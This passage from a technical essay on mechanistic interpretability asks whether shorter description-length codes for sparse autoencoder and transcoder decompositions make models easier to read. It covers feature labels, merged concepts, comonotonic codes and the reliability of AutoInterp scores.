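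In their small classifier of animals and colours, they saved 80 bits by cutting a connection between the two parts, and they say this doesn't raise interpretation complexity. That seems right, because a reader can now understand the colours without knowing anything about the animals. The previous step is less clear. Dividing the single block into parts saved 272 bits but introduced four intermediate numbers that a reader needs to understand. Suppose each needs a label of ten tokens. At GPT-2's loss of 3.3 nats, or about 4.8 bits, per token, the four labels take 190 bits, which is less than the step saved, so it meets the criterion. If each token takes 15.6 bits, the labels take 624 bits and the step doesn't meet it.

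For a large dictionary, the accuracy of the labels matters much more than their length. Ten-token labels for all 25,000 features of the GPT-2 SAE take about 1.2 million bits at the lower rate, less than 1% of the 154 million for the dictionary. Telling the receiver when a typical feature is active takes about 26,000 bits over a million tokens. A ten-token label, which takes 48 bits, is worth sending if it helps a reader who has the text predict the feature well enough to save 0.2% of those 26,000 bits, but a misleading label may save nothing. We could therefore treat labels as a separate two-part code, counting both the labels and the corrections to what a reader would predict from them. None of the published counts discussed so far includes either.

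### Why a shorter description can be harder to read

Letting the parts of a description depend on one another can shorten it, but Ayonrinde and colleagues rule this out. With 25,000 features, a reader might then have to consider about 312 million pairs. Gauderis and colleagues similarly warn about replacing linear parts with fewer nonlinear ones.

Another way is to merge concepts that often occur together. Suppose an SAE has room for two features, and the activations contain three concepts, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. "Court" and "judge" occur together on 8% of tokens and separately on 1% each, and "music" occurs alone on 10%. The single-concept SAE with the lowest error has features for "music" and one of the legal concepts:

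| Features | L0 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "judge" and "music" | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| "court and judge together" and "music" | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The SAE with the merged feature is better on both counts. Mencattini and colleagues derive the general condition for three concepts and conclude that features mix concepts because of how often the concepts occur together, so a better training method alone won't prevent mixing. They also trained SAEs on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions. When they penalised mixing, the SAEs needed more active features or had larger errors.

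But a merged feature isn't always hard to read. Their measure would class "court and judge together" as half mixed, although most readers would recognise it as something like "trial". The measure compares features with a list of concepts the researchers chose, and nobody has such a list for real activations.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives a clearer case because it uses artificial data whose correct features are known. When an SAE could use fewer active features than the data contained, training found features that reconstructed the data better than the correct ones. If an SAE with these wrong features and one with the correct features have the same L0 and dictionary size, the bound gives them equally long lists, so the wrong features would score better because they leave a smaller residual.

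### Choosing a code that favours readable parts

Gauderis and colleagues answer this worry by choosing the code carefully. We can give shorter codewords to parts we expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code lengths of decompositions follow the same order as their interpretation complexity, a shorter decomposition is always at least as easy to interpret, so the parsimony criterion always holds. They call such a code comonotonic.

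The proof is correct, but it assumes a code that we could build only if we already knew which of any two decompositions is easier to understand, which is most of what we wanted to know. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in their classifier example is "naive and not comonotonic", so their guarantee doesn't cover the one case in which they count bits.

We can test the idea on the substitutes for Gemma 3 4B's MLPs. The transcoders took 365 billion bits and the neurons with their linear maps only 23 billion, but the transcoders did far better in the test with two-word phrases. If we measure readability by that test, the ordinary code ranks the two in the wrong order. A comonotonic code could correct this by making the neurons' description longer than 365 billion bits. The Kraft inequality permits that, since it only limits how short codewords can be. But at least 342 billion of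 those bits would reflect our preference for readable parts, and a receiver wouldn't need them to rebuild anything.

Such a code may still be useful for choosing an explanation if everyone agrees on it before seeing the candidates. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that sceptics treat it as a hope that the network has readable parts. If the hope is wrong, the description is only longer than necessary. They also say that being unable to find a shorter decomposition under a comonotonic code shows that the parts have no simpler interpretation. That conclusion requires the right code and a thorough search.

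The evidence on whether shorter descriptions are more readable in practice is hard to interpret. Mencattini and colleagues examined nine published scores for SAEs trained on Gemma activations. They reasoned that if one SAE has both fewer active features and less error than another, it should have to mix concepts more, and so should score worse. But that SAE scored better on AutoInterp, which relies on a language model's judgement of the features, in 89% of such pairs for one type of SAE and 99% for another. They conclude that AutoInterp may be unreliable.

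However, their theorem is about the best possible SAE within each limit, while the pairs consist of SAEs that people have trained, which may not be the best possible. An SAE with more active features and more error may be worse in every respect, including readability. The same result could therefore mean that AutoInterp is sound and that, among trained SAEs, the more compact and accurate ones are also easier to read. That would support the hope behind a comonotonic code, but checking it would require a measure of readability that doesn't depend on AutoInterp.
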